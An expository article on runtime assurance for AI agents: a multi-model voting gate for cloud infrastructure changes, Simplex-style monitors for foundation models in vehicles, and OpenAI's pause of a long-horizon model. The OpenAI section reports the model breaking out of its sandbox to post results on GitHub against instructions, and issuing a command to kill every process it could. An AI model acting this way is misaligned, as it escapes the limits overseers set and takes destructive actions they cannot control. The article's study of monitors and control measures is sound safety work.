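Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA), published in June 2026, checks changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. It belongs to OpenKedge, a platform that He and Yu develop themselves. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a contract that lists the exact change and the conditions that must hold afterwards, for instance that at least one backup exists. It attaches a signed record of the evidence it used.
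2. The system scores the possible consequences.
3. A panel of two, four or seven language models reviews the contract. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. None of them can change the infrastructure.
4. The system weights the votes by each model's past reliability and compares the total with a threshold. Some roles can veto the change.
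5. A separate gate verifies the signatures and confirms that the relevant part of the system has not changed since the vote. Only then does it carry out the change.

The consequence score, from 0 to 1, is

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_{\text{base}})(1 - \eta U), \qquad R_{\text{base}} = \max(BP,\ \gamma I,\ \lambda D)$$

$B$ is the share of the infrastructure affected, $P$ the level of privilege required, $I$ the irreversibility, $D$ the sensitivity of the data and $U$ the uncertainty of the evidence. The operator sets the weights $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

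Because the formula uses the largest risk rather than the average, an irreversible deletion with $I = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ scores 1 however few files it affects. A request from another agent to add capacity to a website, with $B = 0.2$, $P = 0.3$ and no other risk, scores 0.06 if the evidence is complete. If the measurements are out of date, with $U = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the score rises to 0.44. The final decision is still yes or no, but scrutiny increases with the score, through a larger panel and a higher threshold.

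He and Yu compared SQA with simpler checks on simulated changes:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA's mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The lowest figure is two approvals in 600 trials, in which He and Yu ran 120 unsafe changes five times each. They generated the changes from templates, labelled them themselves and left ambiguous cases out of these results. The comparison is still informative because all the methods faced the same cases. A panel of identical models did no better than an agent reviewing itself, so the benefit comes largely from mixing different models. When He and Yu simulated reviewers that always fail together, SQA approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

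The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. He and Yu consider these times acceptable for configuration changes but not for fast operations such as routing network traffic.

### Measured reductions and proofs

He and Yu prove that under SQA no change can take place without a valid approval, provided that every change goes through the gate and the signing keys are secure. They do not claim that every approved change is safe. The judgement of whether a change is safe is probabilistic, and they write that its error rate needs measuring again when the models or the operating conditions change.

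NASA's theorem for vehicles is stronger because, if its premises hold, it covers anything the primary controller might do. An error rate of 0.3% is an average over a particular set of proposals. If an agent submitted 100 versions of an unsafe change, each with an independent 0.3% chance of approval, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was approved. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the risk does not build up with each attempt under a valid invariance proof. Limiting the number of attempts would help, for example by suspending an agent's permission to change the database after three rejections.

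Engineers can prove some properties of software agents the same way they do for vehicles. Suppose every payment goes through a gate that keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would take the day's spending above $500. The agent then cannot spend more than $500 a day, whatever the language model proposes. The proof is simple because the state is a single number and the gate controls every change to it, but it does not establish that the money went to the right person.

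Designers can combine such hard limits with statistical checks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement is enough for language-model agents, because designers cannot list every possible failure in advance. The spending limit, for example, works for unforeseen purchases but does not stop an agent from deleting a backup.

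### A Simplex layer for foundation models in physical systems

Vehicles and robots are also starting to use *foundation models*, which include language models and related models for images and actions. The October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes surrounding these models with a Simplex layer, so that a machine can use a model's abilities without giving it unlimited authority.

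Under this proposal, the foundation model helps interpret the scene and plan. Its output goes into an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties, which the monitor can check against formal rules. A verified backup controller can brake, hover or continue at restricted speed.

Under the proposal, the monitor restricts authority in stages as uncertainty grows. It can first tighten the operating conditions, then correct or reject individual actions, as a shield does, and finally switch to the verified controller. A delivery drone in thickening fog, for example, could first be slowed, then be allowed to land only on marked pads, and finally hover or return under the verified controller. The first two stages are intermediate modes if the designer also adds a rule for lifting the limits when the fog clears. The agenda describes how authority is reduced but gives no conditions for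 restoring it.

Physical systems have equations of motion, so a guarantee for the backup is more realistic here than for an agent that manages files. But somebody still has to turn phrases such as "a safe landing site" into exact conditions. And if the description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor can apply those conditions correctly and still allow a collision. The thresholds for intervening would come partly from testing, which the agenda distinguishes from formal guarantees. The agenda reports no test of the complete design.

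### OpenAI's pause and limited return

A 2026 case shows graded restriction in practice, although people made the main decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July that year, describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

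In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another case, steps that could each look acceptable added up to an outcome that nobody would have approved, so checking actions one at a time was not enough.

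OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then examines what happened and can resume it if the alarm was false. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited internal access.

The session monitor is latched, and the user decides whether to release it. The user usually wants the task finished, so they may resume too readily. He and Yu also warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. OpenAI writes that its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

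To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. Whether that is low severity depends on what else was running. The before-and-after comparison is also less exact because the model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay.

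In the same account, OpenAI states that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed several weeks earlier. It does not disclose:

- the model's name, how many people used it or how many incidents occurred;
- how long the pause lasted;
- what share of unwanted actions the monitor catches, or how often it raises a false alarm;
- what limited access allows, or what would lead the company to widen it or pause it again.

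The model does useful work under restrictions, so the arrangement passes the first test for an intermediate mode. Outsiders cannot judge whether it passes the second, because the limits are not public. The published account contains no rule that would satisfy the third.

A rule that widens an agent's access after a period without serious incidents would need a long period. Suppose a company widened access after 1,000 hours without a serious incident. If the risk per hour is constant, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that serious incidents occur less than about once every 330 hours. The chance of one during a three-day task that the model does alone could still be almost one in five.
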